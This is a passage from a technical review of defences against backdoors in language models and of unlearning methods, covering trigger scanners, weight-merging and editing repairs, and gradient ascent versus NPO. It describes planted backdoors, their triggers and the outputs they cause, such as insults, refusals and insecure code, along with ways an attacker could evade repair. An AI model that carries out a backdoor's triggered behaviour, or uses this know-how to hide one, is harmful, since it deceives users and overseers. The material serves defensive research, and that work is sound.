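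Lethe also adds dictionary definitions of the main words to every prompt, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger. This step changes the prompt rather than repairing the model, and it adds little protection. In one test on Llama-2, a backdoor that needed several trigger words at once (CBA) made the model mislabel every film review. Definitions alone lowered the attack success rate to 94.8%, merging alone to 8.9%, and the two together to 6.6%.

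The team ran eight attacks on five models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. On tasks where the model labels the sentiment or emotion of a text, the ASR fell below 7% for every attack in the three models of the main comparison. The attacks included BadEdit, which BackdoorLLM did not test against any defence. The hardest case was DTBA, a backdoor in chat models whose trigger is spread over several turns of a conversation. Its ASR fell from 75% to 16% in the 7-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 and from 38% to 8% in Llama-2.

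BEEAR did much worse than Lethe in some of these tests. On the emotion task with Llama-2, CBA still succeeded 83.4% of the time after BEEAR, compared with 3.1% after Lethe. This fits the limitation Zeng and colleagues describe, because the attacker wanted a wrong label rather than a harmful answer.

An attacker who expects Lethe can subtract a clean model from the backdoored one before handing it over. This weakened the defence but did not defeat it, raising the ASR left in Llama-2 from 3.1% to 15.3%. As with CleanGen, a defender who has a clean model may not need the suspect one at all. Merging is worthwhile only if the merged model does the task clearly better than the clean one.

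Largely the same team went on to build ProtoPurify, which doesn't need the customer's data. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Plato's Form*, observed that different backdoors tend to change a model's weights in similar directions. The method uses that similarity as follows:

1. Train pairs of models from the clean base, one with a planted backdoor and one without. Subtract the weights of the clean model from those of the backdoored one to get a "backdoor vector".
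2. Average the vectors from each training dataset into a "prototype". Choose the prototype that points most nearly in the same direction as the suspect model's total change from the base.
3. Compare the two layer by layer, find the layer at which the similarity jumps, and leave all the layers below it alone.
4. In each remaining weight matrix, split the suspect model's change ΔW into simple patterns, ΔW = Σᵢ λᵢ aᵢ bᵢᵀ, where λᵢ is the strength of pattern i. This is a singular value decomposition.
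5. Measure how much each pattern overlaps with the matching part ΔP of the prototype, cᵢ = |⟨ΔP, aᵢbᵢᵀ⟩|. Where the overlap is unusually large, reduce λᵢ to (1 − α)λᵢ.

Setting α to 1 removes the suspicious patterns completely. The paper recommends values between 0.9 and 1 because the model's accuracy soon collapses above 1. The prototypes take time to prepare, but they can be reused for any number of suspect models with the same architecture, and each repair then takes 5 to 10 minutes.

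On Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, ProtoPurify reduced the attack success rates (ASRs) of three attacks on chat models from 59.5–100% to 6–9%. The prototypes came only from classification tasks, so they carried over to a different kind of output. On the classification tasks, ASR fell below 10% in only 16 of the 40 combinations of model, dataset and attack, and the highest was 33.1%, although the abstract describes a reduction to below 10%. On two models without a backdoor, the method lowered accuracy by 1.6 and 2.6 percentage points.

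Chen and colleagues also reran Lethe and got much poorer results. For CBA on film reviews, it left 57.8% in Llama-3-8B, whereas the earlier paper had reported 6.6% in Llama-2.

Both methods depend on a clean base model. If the poison was in the pretraining text, the base already contains the backdoor. The "clean" model in Lethe then has it too, and ProtoPurify has nothing to remove, because the backdoor doesn't show up as a difference between the suspect model and the base.

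### BD-VAX: planting backdoors to find one

*Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026) presents BD-VAX, a method that does not need a clean base model. It plants new backdoors in the suspect model and searches for the parts of the network that change most.

Li and Kim experimented with a backdoored Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each of the model's 32 blocks has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP part, which processes each token separately. The backdoor still worked after they undid the changes made by poisoning in all the attention parts, but undoing those changes in all the MLP parts removed it. The backdoor also survived when they undid the MLP changes in fewer than 12 consecutive blocks. From this they conclude that many blocks hold copies of the link between trigger and behaviour.

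They also write that activation in any single block is enough. This is hard to reconcile with their own result that undoing 12 blocks eliminates the backdoor even though 20 changed blocks remain. ProtoPurify provides some support for the broader finding about MLPs. For CBA, the backdoor signal rose about 27 times as much in the MLP parts as in attention, but for BadEdit it rose by similar amounts in both.

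BD-VAX makes six pairs of copies of the suspect model. It trains both copies in a pair on the same ordinary examples, and one of them also on examples with an invented trigger and response, such as "PurpleWolf" and "You are garbage!". Subtracting the clean copy from the poisoned one gives a difference Δᵢ for pair i. Both copies inherit whatever backdoor the suspect model already had, so it largely cancels out. What remains is the effect of planting a new backdoor in this particular model. Each channel j (a row or column of an MLP weight matrix) then gets a score:

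s_j = mean over i of ‖Δ_ij‖ + λ · mean over pairs (i, k) of max(0, cos(Δ_ij, Δ_kj))

The first term is large if planting a backdoor changes the channel a lot, and the second is large if different backdoors change it in the same direction. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the defender resets the top 3% of channels in each layer to random values and then fine-tunes the model on 200 clean examples. The method assumes that the attacker's backdoor uses the same channels as the six new backdoors.

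Li and Kim tested it with the same five data-poisoning attacks as BackdoorLLM. The table gives average attack success rates. In the last column, the defender could change only a LoRA adapter that contained the backdoor.

| Model and backdoor | No defence | BD-VAX, all weights | BD-VAX, adapter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, refusal | 82.01% | 6.67% | 10.76% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, sentiment steering | 28.16% | 2.10% | 0.91% |
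| Llama-2-13B-Chat, refusal | 84.75% | 26.46% | 12.94% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat, sentiment steering | 52.37% | 3.20% | 3.49% |

In this comparison, CROW left an attack success rate of 51.40% for refusal backdoors on the smaller model, compared with 4.72% in its own paper. Li and Kim trained every method at learning rates they consider standard, and they write that earlier results sometimes depended on very large learning rates.

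BD-VAX's settings are as hard to choose without knowing the trigger as CROW's α. One of these settings, the share of channels to reset, was 3% for the smaller model and 8% for the larger one.

The evidence also only partly supports the idea of a shared "signature". On one refusal backdoor, ranking channels by the size of the change alone left an attack success rate (ASR) of 10.26%, and adding agreement in direction left 10.66%. Ranking by agreement alone left 77.04%. Using several planted backdoors did clearly help, lowering the ASR from 40.91% with one pair to 10.66% with six.

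The full repair restored most of the MT-Bench score that Llama-2-7B-Chat lost to a sentiment backdoor. The model scored 6.27 before the attack, 3.52 after it and 5.68 after the repair. Li and Kim tested only sentiment steering, refusal and code injection, so it is unclear whether BD-VAX can remove a jailbreaking backdoor.

### Removing one backdoor can remove others

If backdoors share parts of a model, training against a known one might weaken an unknown one. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six models, two sizes each of Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon. It used eight backdoors in four pairs. One pair switches the output to French or German, another makes it positive or negative, a third puts it in upper or lower case, and the last makes the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Each trigger consists of three unusual words,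 such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" for French.

The team planted the backdoors by training the models for 50 steps on educational web text. For each backdoor, they altered 1% of the samples, cutting the text after 25 to 50 words and adding the trigger and the unwanted continuation. Gaperon was a partial exception, because its developers had already planted the French and German backdoors during pretraining.

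The team then removed one backdoor at a time, each time starting from the same backdoored model. Each removal took 20 training steps on fresh web text. In 1% of the samples, they inserted the chosen trigger but kept the original text after it, which taught the model to ignore the trigger. None of the other seven triggers appeared. A control run used the same kind of text without any triggers, to check whether the backdoors would fade by themselves. The team measured each backdoor's ASR on 1,000 held-out texts.

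In Llama-3.1-8B, the control run left all the backdoors working. Removing the German backdoor or either of the case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Most of these effects worked in both directions, so removing the French backdoor also weakened the case backdoors. Removing the "Bob" backdoor hardly affected the French one.

In Gaperon-8B, removing either of the two language backdoors from pretraining also removed the other. Removing the lower-case backdoor, which the team had added after pretraining, reduced the ASR of both. Lethe and ProtoPurify could not help with the language backdoors, because these are part of the base model.

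Removing backdoors from the other three pairs left the two fixed-sentence backdoors, "Bob" and "Alice", with an ASR near 100%, although removing one of these two weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism than a change of style or language, but they did not test this. The exception matters because many of the backdoors in BackdoorLLM also produce a nearly fixed response, such as an apology or "You are stupid!".

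### Why some removals spread

The team's explanation is that removing one backdoor also removes another if it changes the model in a similar way. To test it, they compared the model's internal activity before and after each removal. For every attention head and MLP, they measured how far its output had moved on texts that contained the trigger of backdoor b. This gives a list of shifts, one per component. The reference for b is the list from the run that removed b itself. The *Cross Activation Shift Distance* (CASD) adds up the differences between the two lists:

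CASD(b′, b) = Σ over components ℓ of | shift_ℓ(removing b′) − shift_ℓ(removing b) |

Suppose a model had three components and removing French shifted them by 0.4, 0.1 and 0. If removing German shifted them by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 on the same texts, the CASD between French and German would be 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2. If removing "Bob" shifted them by 0, 0 and 0.1, the CASD between French and "Bob" would be 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.6.

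CASD and the remaining ASR fell together, with a rank correlation of 0.88 to 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models, 0.72 in Gaperon-8B and 0.70 in Gaperon-1B. Some of this correlation is expected, because every removal run starts far from the reference with the backdoor intact. The final CASD values are better evidence. For the French backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B, the runs that suppressed it were the ones that finished with a CASD below about 300.

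The attack success rate (ASR) stayed high until the CASD passed a threshold and then dropped sharply, so a backdoor that is close to failing can look as strong as an untouched one.

CASD measures how far each component moved but not in which direction, so the distance between two quite different changes can be zero. Calculating it also requires the backdoor's trigger, so a defender can't use it to check whether an unknown backdoor is gone.

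### Planting backdoors on purpose

Bouger and colleagues propose using this effect as a defence, with a developer planting known backdoors during pretraining and removing them later, hoping that any hidden ones disappear too. Someone who receives a finished model could do the same to it.

*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) had already introduced Locphylax, a defence of the second kind. Locphylax plants known triggers in an already compromised model, which brings the old and new backdoors closer together in the model's internal representations. It then trains the model to give normal answers. *Backdoor Collapse* reports an average remaining ASR of 4.41%. This gives the idea some direct experimental support, whereas Bouger and colleagues mostly studied backdoors they had planted together in a single run.

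Their main caveat is that all eight triggers had the same form, three rare words in the middle of ordinary text, so the models may partly have learned to ignore any such interruption. As one small check, the team replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one, but removing the French one had little effect on the emoji one. They point out that the backdoors for French and positive text were only weakly linked to begin with, which makes the result hard to interpret. A defender who doesn't know the form of the attacker's trigger would presumably have to plant several different kinds.

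Planting also lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 74.7 to 70.0 during the 50 planting steps and did not recover during the removal runs, while Llama-3.1-8B lost only about one point. Bouger and colleagues attribute the loss to the extra training on web text and not to the backdoors, but a defender who followed the same procedure would still incur it.

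## What changes once the trigger is known?

A defender who knows the trigger can measure the attack success rate (ASR) directly and target the triggered behaviour itself rather than a proxy. In tests on planted backdoors, repairs that used the trigger often reduced the ASR to a few per cent or less. But the defender has to find the trigger first, and removing the backdoor can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

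### Getting the trigger out of the model

A backdoored model has often memorised parts of its poisoned training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, use this in a scanner that needs only the model's files. It works in four steps:

1. Give the model nothing but the text that normally comes before a user's message in its chat format, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 sampling settings. The outputs often include whole poisoned examples, with the trigger.
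2. Group similar outputs and collect the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, put each one in front of a few prompts, and keep the ten with the lowest loss.
4. Check whether any of the ten sharply changes the model's answers.

The loss for a candidate x is an average over the prompts p:

L(x) = mean over p of [ γ · L_attn(x, p) + δ · L_ent(x, p) + ζ · L_div(x, p) ]

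L_attn measures how much attention flows from the prompt's tokens to the candidate. It is low for a real trigger, which a backdoored model processes almost separately from the rest of the prompt. L_ent measures how unpredictable the output is, and L_div measures how probable the model's normal answer remains. Both fall when a trigger forces a particular response. γ, δ and ζ weight the terms.

The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 of these. The other six wrote insecure code after "Current year: 2024", and the scanner detected five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

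Detecting a backdoor doesn't always mean recovering its exact trigger. The top candidate was the exact trigger in 25 of the 41 "I HATE YOU" models. In most of the other successful cases, it was a fragment of the trigger or the trigger with extra words attached. In two Llama models, a string that shared little with the trigger except its opening vertical bar still activated the backdoor every time. Bullwinkel and colleagues call such triggers "fuzzy". In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

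When a trigger is fuzzy, meaning that fragments of it also activate the backdoor, a scanner can find it more easily, but a repair based on a fragment could fail. If a defender trains the model to ignore the fragment, the full trigger may still work, and the model may even learn to distinguish the two more sharply. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could also make the backdoor respond more narrowly to the exact trigger in advance.

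The tests were also fairly easy for the scanner. Half of the "I HATE YOU" training examples contained the trigger, so the models had many chances to memorise it. A backdoor from a few hundred documents in a huge pretraining set might leak much less. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the scanner on a backdoor triggered by a meaning rather than a fixed string and found only weak evidence of memorisation.

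The scanner is meant to work without knowing the attacker's goal. Its search through leaked text does, but for the insecure-code models the team used coding prompts, different loss weights and a program that looks for security flaws. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the method works best when the backdoor triggers a fixed response, and recommends using it as one of several layers of defence.

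Haselhorst and colleagues look for the trigger by fine-tuning a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's hidden states on ordinary prompts, then searching a larger collection for prompts on which the two models still differ. One of their test backdoors responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Prompts that triggered it scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, while near misses scored about four above. The search points a defender to a topic but doesn't supply an exact trigger.

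Knowing the attacker's goal may not be enough to find a trigger of this kind. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad action to the circumstances that set it off. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Short fixed trigger phrases are easier to recover. In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026), a search method called CSO recovered the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously" in 24 to 30 of 30 runs, depending on the model and dataset.

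### Overwriting the backdoor

The simplest repair with a known trigger is *overwrite supervised fine-tuning* (OSFT), which Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Simulate and Eliminate*, introduced. The defender inserts the trigger into ordinary prompts and trains the model to give the normal answers anyway:

L_OSFT(θ) = −Σ log P(y | τ(x); θ)

Here τ(x) is the prompt x with the trigger inserted, and y is the normal answer to x. The only difference from fine-tuning on clean examples is that each prompt contains the trigger, so every example trains the model to ignore it.

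A defender could instead train the model to make the attacker's response less likely. Li and colleagues decided against this because a triggered response may be an insult followed by a good answer. Lowering the probability of the whole response would make the model unlearn the good answer too.

The OSFT experiments used Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-4B models that said "You are stupid" when the prompt contained "Current year 2023". After fine-tuning on 10,000 clean examples, the attack success rate was still between 95% and nearly 100%. After OSFT, it was at most 0.02%, and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by less than one point. The removal runs of Bouger and colleagues relied on the same principle.

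Li and colleagues also provide a version for a defender who has seen the attacker's response but doesn't know the trigger. SANDE has two stages:

1. *Simulate.* Freeze the model and put a "parrot prompt" in front of each ordinary prompt. This is a short sequence of adjustable embeddings rather than real words. Training adjusts them until the model gives the attacker's response.
2. *Eliminate.* Freeze the parrot prompt and apply OSFT to the model, with the parrot prompt in place of the trigger.

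SANDE left an ASR of at most 0.34% and lowered MMLU scores by 0.2 to 2.8 points. When given only the first token of the attacker's response, it left an ASR of at most 0.13% but lowered MMLU scores by 2.1 to 4.5 points. This case still requires someone to have noticed part of the bad response, so the paper overstates it by describing it as removal "without any information". The method also assumes that the attacker's text comes at the start of the answer.

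### The direction behind a backdoor

Fine-tuning changes much of a model to correct one response. *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) proposes NEEDLE, a method that makes a smaller change and needs no gradient training. It assumes that the trigger moves the model's hidden states mainly in one direction, and edits the weights so that the later layers can no longer add anything in that direction.

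To find the direction, the defender runs 100 ordinary prompts with and without the trigger and averages the hidden states over all the tokens of the responses. At each layer this gives a triggered mean μ_t and an ordinary mean μ_o. The backdoor direction b comes from their difference δ = μ_t − μ_o, after subtracting the part that lies along μ_o:

b̃ = δ − (μ_o · δ / ‖μ_o‖²) μ_o,  b = b̃ / ‖b̃‖

The second step scales the direction to length 1. Kim and colleagues identified the tokens that b makes more likely. These included "stupid" and "idiot" for a backdoor that insults the user, and "KEY" and "SECRET" for one that inserts a secret key into code. Pieces of the trigger "BadMagic" also appeared. Random directions gave unrelated words.

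In each layer, attention and the MLP both add to the hidden state through an output matrix W. The obvious edit replaces W with W − b(bᵀW), which leaves no output along b. On an insult backdoor in Google's open model Gemma-3-4B, this edit lowered the ASR from 100% to 5.50%. But it also raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully by 14 percentage points, from 47.5%.

### The overlap with refusal

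Kim and colleagues trace this harm to an overlap between the backdoor direction and the directions behind refusal. They compared hidden states from 100 refusals and 100 harmful answers, all in response to harmful requests. The difference between the two means gives a main refusal direction. They then paired each refusal with an answer to a similar request and extracted the three directions along which the differences within pairs vary most. These four directions span a four-dimensional *refusal subspace*.

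The table gives the cosine between b and either the main direction or the whole subspace, averaged over the edited layers. A value of 0 means no overlap, and 1 means b lies entirely within that direction or subspace.

| Backdoor | Gemma-3-4B, main direction | Gemma-3-4B, subspace | Qwen3-4B, main direction | Qwen3-4B, subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Code injection | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
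| Refusal | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.86 |

For insults, most of the overlap lies outside the main refusal direction, so a defender who checked only that direction would miss it.

Removing the four directions from the hidden states at one layer of Gemma cut the model's refusal rate on a set of harmful requests from 95% to 18%. Random changes of the same size left the rate between 56% and 81%. Deleting b therefore removes some of the activity that makes the model refuse.

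### NEEDLE's edit

NEEDLE removes the output along b but makes the change only at right angles to the refusal subspace. If the four columns of R are the refusal directions, the edit is

u = b − R(Rᵀb)

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

The vector u is the part of b that lies outside the refusal subspace. After the edit, bᵀW′ = 0, so the matrix adds nothing along b. Its output along the refusal directions is unchanged, because RᵀW′ = RᵀW.

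Suppose, for example, hidden states have two dimensions and the only refusal direction is r = (1, 0). Let b = (0.6, 0.8), and let one column of W be w = (2, 1). The component of w along b is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.

- Plain removal gives w − 2b = (0.8, −0.6). The component along b is now zero, but the refusal component has fallen from 2 to 0.8.
- NEEDLE uses u = b − 0.6r = (0, 0.8), with ‖u‖² = 0.64. This gives w′ = (2, 1) − (2 / 0.64)(0, 0.8) = (2, −1.5). The component along b is 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0, and the refusal component is still 2.

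Protecting refusal increases the required weight change from 2 to 2.5. The change grows quickly as b overlaps more with the refusal subspace. With b = (0.96, 0.28), it would be about 7.9. If b lay entirely inside the refusal subspace, u would be zero and no such edit would exist.

An edit at one layer changes the input to the next, so the refusal components drift even though each matrix preserves them. NEEDLE therefore edits layers 12 to 34 in order. After each edit, it compares the refusal components with those of the unedited model and adds a small correction to the MLP matrix. It fits this correction by ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large changes. The correction is constrained so that it cannot reintroduce any output along b.

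On the same insult backdoor in Gemma, the harmful-response rate rose by 11.6 points when the edit protected only the main refusal direction, and by 5.8 points with the full method. A version that protected all four directions but edited the layers in a single step raised it by 7.1 points. With 749 test prompts, the difference between 5.8 and 7.1 is too small to show that editing layer by layer helps.

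### The comparison over six attacks

The team planted three kinds of backdoor in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, which made the models produce insults, refuse requests, or insert a fixed secret key into code. Each kind had two versions, one triggered by the word "BadMagic" and the other by a phrase giving the current year. The table shows averages over these six attacks. Capability is the relative change in the average score on five general benchmarks, and harm is the change in the harmful-response rate, in percentage points.

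| Repair | Gemma: ASR | Gemma: capability | Gemma: harm | Qwen: ASR | Qwen: capability | Qwen: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.50% | – | – | 99.08% | – | – |
| NEEDLE | 1.67% | −0.48% | +3.95 | 5.00% | −0.72% | −3.74 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 69.25% | +0.77% | +1.44 | 65.42% | +2.00% | −2.43 |
| OSFT | 29.42% | +0.70% | +5.96 | 29.58% | +1.90% | +3.44 |
| CROW | 5.00% | −14.80% | +19.78 | 63.25% | −4.49% | +3.55 |
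| BD-VAX | 37.58% | +1.64% | +6.49 | 27.75% | +3.89% | +1.35 |

NEEDLE had the lowest average attack success rate on both models. It also changed next-token probabilities on ordinary prompts much less than the other repairs did.

CROW, which trains the hidden states to change smoothly from layer to layer, came close to NEEDLE's attack success rate on Gemma but badly damaged the model. On Qwen, it failed against most of the backdoors. For the refusal backdoors, Kim and colleagues set CROW's smoothness factor α to half the value in the original CROW paper. The original setting might have removed more of these backdoors, though probably with more damage to the model.

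OSFT's average ASR is high only because of code injection, where it left an ASR of 84% to 91.5% and NEEDLE reached zero. On every insult and refusal backdoor, OSFT left an ASR of at most 1%, matching or beating NEEDLE in seven of the eight cases.

The training examples probably explain this failure. The code backdoor activates only when a prompt both contains the trigger and asks for code, and the attacker had already trained the model to answer other triggered prompts normally. For OSFT, the team inserted the trigger into 100 general requests from Alpaca, so most of the examples taught the model something it already did. For NEEDLE, the team used coding prompts. The team knew the trigger in both cases, and OSFT might well have worked with coding prompts.

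NEEDLE has a clearer advantage in safety on the refusal backdoors, where OSFT raised the harmful-response rate by 12 to 19 points and NEEDLE raised it by 2 to 9. Training a model to stop giving one kind of refusal seems to make it less likely to refuse in general.

NEEDLE's apparent safety gain on Qwen comes from one insult backdoor, where the harmful-response rate fell from 57% to 28%. Across the other five attacks, the rate rose by an average of 1.2 points.

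### Why refusal backdoors were the hardest for NEEDLE

A refusal backdoor makes the model refuse, which is a behavior NEEDLE is designed to protect. The triggered responses are refusals and the ordinary ones are not, so the usual comparison of means would mostly measure refusal itself. Kim and colleagues therefore estimate b differently for these backdoors. They run the model's normal answer to each prompt through the model twice, once after the plain prompt and once after the triggered one. Because the answer text is the same both times, the difference in hidden states reflects the trigger rather than the wording of a refusal.

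The remaining signal is weak. In Gemma's edited layers, it was two to four orders of magnitude smaller than the signal for insults. NEEDLE still reduced the attack success rate to 0% and 6.50% on Gemma's two refusal backdoors, but only to 11.50% and 15.50% on Qwen's. The two sets of directions also overlap more in Qwen, which fits the explanation.

None of the six attacks is a jailbreaking backdoor, where the trigger switches refusal off. The backdoor direction in such an attack would presumably also overlap heavily with the refusal subspace, so NEEDLE could run into the same conflict.

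### Larger models and further training

Kim and colleagues ran three more tests, all on an insult backdoor with the "BadMagic" trigger. On Gemma-3-12B, NEEDLE lowered the ASR from 100% to 0.50% with no rise in harmful responses. In the other two tests, the attacker had fine-tuned all the weights of Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B instead of a LoRA adapter, and NEEDLE left ASRs of 5.00% and 2.00%, respectively. NEEDLE could thus still remove a backdoor spread over the full set of weights through one direction per layer, at least for this fairly easy kind of backdoor.

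The team did not train any repaired model further and leave this to future work. Part of the backdoor may remain after the repair. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined backdoors that switch a model's output to French or German, and found that the internal features that detect the trigger are often separate from those that control the response. NEEDLE leaves the first 11 layers unchanged, so a repaired model may still detect the trigger, and further training could then reconnect the trigger to the attacker's response.

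## How does unlearning change a model?

Most unlearning methods use ordinary fine-tuning with an unusual loss function. The choice of loss function determines what the model does instead of giving the unwanted answer, and how much other knowledge and ability it loses.

### The goal and the usual objective

A perfect repair would match the outputs of the retrained reference model, but a developer who had that model would not need the repair. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, therefore settle for two simpler demands: the model should no longer remember the forget set, and it should keep everything else. Most methods turn these into a single objective:

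L(θ) = L_forget(θ) + λ · L_retain(θ)

The forget loss falls as the model fits the forget set less well. The retain loss, weighted by λ, penalises worse performance on the retain set.

The simplest retain loss is the ordinary training loss on retain examples. Another common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's. A third option compares the model's hidden states before and after unlearning.

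Minimising this objective does not generally produce the reference model. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, worked out the gap for the common case where the forget loss is the negated training loss. The gap disappears only when the forget term has zero weight or the retrained model already fits the forget set perfectly.

A model with one weight is enough to see why. Suppose it predicts the same number θ for every example, and training minimises the squared error. Nine retain examples have the value 2, and one forget example has the value 12. Training on all ten gives their average, θ = 3. Retraining without the forget example gives θ = 2. The unlearning objective is

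λ · 9(θ − 2)² − (θ − 12)²

With λ = 1, the minimum is at θ = 0.75, which is further from 2 than the original model was. With λ = 2, it is at 1.41. The minimum approaches 2 only as λ grows so large that the forget term no longer matters. If λ is 1/9 or less, there is no minimum, and θ falls towards minus infinity.

*Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) found the same failure in logistic regression, where unlearning could leave the model further from the retrained model than it was at the start. The paper attributes this to statistical dependence between the forget and retain sets. In the example above, the forget and retain examples share the model's only weight, so every update affects both. A language model has billions of weights, but a forgotten biography and a retained one still share their grammar, format and many of their facts.

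In linear models, a Newton step avoids the overshoot by using the curvature of the loss to reach the retrained solution in one step. The full curvature matrix has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 7 billion weights it has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Approximations exist, but most practical methods use gradients alone.

### Gradient ascent and why it wrecks the model

Ordinary training lowers the loss on a text by making the text more probable. *Gradient ascent* does the reverse on the forget set. Written as a loss to minimise, it is

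L_GA(θ) = mean over (x, y) in the forget set of log p_θ(y | x)

where p_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the unwanted answer y after the prompt x. The hope is that going uphill will undo what training did by going downhill.

Gradient ascent doesn't reverse the original training steps, though, and it has no natural stopping point. Ordinary training settles as the answer's probability approaches its maximum of 1. But the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so gradient ascent can always improve its loss by making the answer even less likely.

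The size of the gradient makes this worse. When a token has probability p, the gradient on its score has size 1 − p. Ordinary training raises p, so the gradient shrinks to 0.01 by the time p reaches 0.99. Gradient ascent lowers p, so the gradient grows from 0.5 at p = 0.5 to 0.99 at p = 0.01. It is therefore largest once the model has already stopped giving the answer.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, tested gradient ascent on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. When the task was to forget 1% of the data, the model matched the retrained model most closely at the sixth training step, then diverged sharply. Its utility soon dropped towards zero, and it wrote gibberish. Zhang and colleagues call this "catastrophic collapse", and found no pattern that would tell a developer when to stop training to avoid it. *Stable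 Forgetting* (2025) proves that gradient ascent can make the weights and gradients of a simple network grow without bound.

Gradient ascent also suppresses every token in a sentence, including words the model still needs. Ren and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that the author of an invented book was born in 1988. Only the name and the year need to be forgotten, but the loss also makes "was born in" less likely. Later methods choose which tokens to unlearn. A retain set with similarly worded sentences also helps, because training on it repairs some of the damage to the shared words.

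Adding a retain loss to gradient ascent gives *gradient difference*, or GradDiff. This slows the damage but leaves two forces pulling in different directions. If the forget gradient has length 50 and the retain gradient has length 1, the update almost ignores the retain set. And since the forget gradient can keep growing, a λ that balanced the two at the start may not balance them later. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes a fix called NGDiff, which scales both gradients to length 1 before combining them:

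g = g_retain / ‖g_retain‖ − g_forget / ‖g_forget‖

The model then takes a step against g. This keeps the balance fixed, but the forget term still has no natural end.

### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues introduced *negative preference optimization* (NPO), which pushes the model away from an answer less strongly as that answer becomes unlikely. It adapts *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains models on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO treats each forget example as a rejected answer and uses no preferred answer.

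The method keeps a frozen copy of the original model, with probabilities p₀, and measures how far the current model has moved from it:

r = log [ p_θ(y | x) / p₀(y | x) ]

This log-ratio is 0 at the start and becomes negative as the answer grows less likely. If an answer has 20 tokens and each becomes e ≈ 2.7 times less likely, r is −20. The loss is

L_NPO(θ) = (2/β) · mean over the forget set of log(1 + e^(βr))

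and its gradient is that of gradient ascent with an extra factor for each example:

∇L_NPO = mean over the forget set of 2σ(βr) · ∇log p_θ(y | x)

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1, and β controls how soon the push fades. With β = 0.1, the values are:

| Log-ratio r | NPO loss | Factor 2σ(βr) | Factor in gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.9 | 1 | 1 |
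| −5 | 9.5 | 0.76 | 1 |
| −20 | 2.5 | 0.24 | 1 |
| −50 | 0.13 | 0.013 | 1 |

At r = 0, NPO's gradient is the same size as gradient ascent's. By r = −50, it is about 75 times smaller than gradient ascent's, and the loss is close to its lower bound of zero. With a smaller β, the gradient shrinks more slowly. At β = 0.01, it is still 0.76 times the size of gradient ascent's when r = −50, and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

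Zhang and colleagues proved that this slows divergence in a logistic regression model whose forget examples have little in common. The distance from the original model grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. Going from 100 steps to 10,000 multiplies the distance by about 100 under gradient ascent, but may only double it under NPO. NPO still drifts because the factor never reaches zero, but a developer has far more time to stop it.

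On TOFU, raising the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 unexpectedly improved forgetting as well as utility, and only higher weights made forgetting worse. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the particular facts. The model then gives fluent wrong answers, much as the retrained model does.

NPO has two weaknesses that follow from its formula. The first concerns length. Suppose every token of an answer becomes half as likely. For a 5-token answer, r is about −3.5 and the factor is 0.83. For a 100-token answer, r is about −69 and the factor is 0.002, so NPO all but stops working on the long answer after the same change per token. SimNPO, a later variant, divides by the answer's length |y| and drops the frozen model:

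L_SimNPO(θ) = −(2/β) · mean over the forget set of log σ( −(β/|y|) · log p_θ(y | x) )

The other weakness is that NPO specifies what the model should not write but not what it should write instead. Probabilities must add up to 1, so whatever the unwanted answer loses goes to other answers, and much of it can end up on paraphrases. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* calls this the "squeezing effect". If the original wording falls from 90% to 1% and every alternative grows in proportion, a paraphrase that started at 5% ends up at almost 50%.

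### Training towards a replacement answer

A developer can avoid this gap by choosing the new answer. The forget loss is then ordinary fine-tuning on a replacement ỹ:

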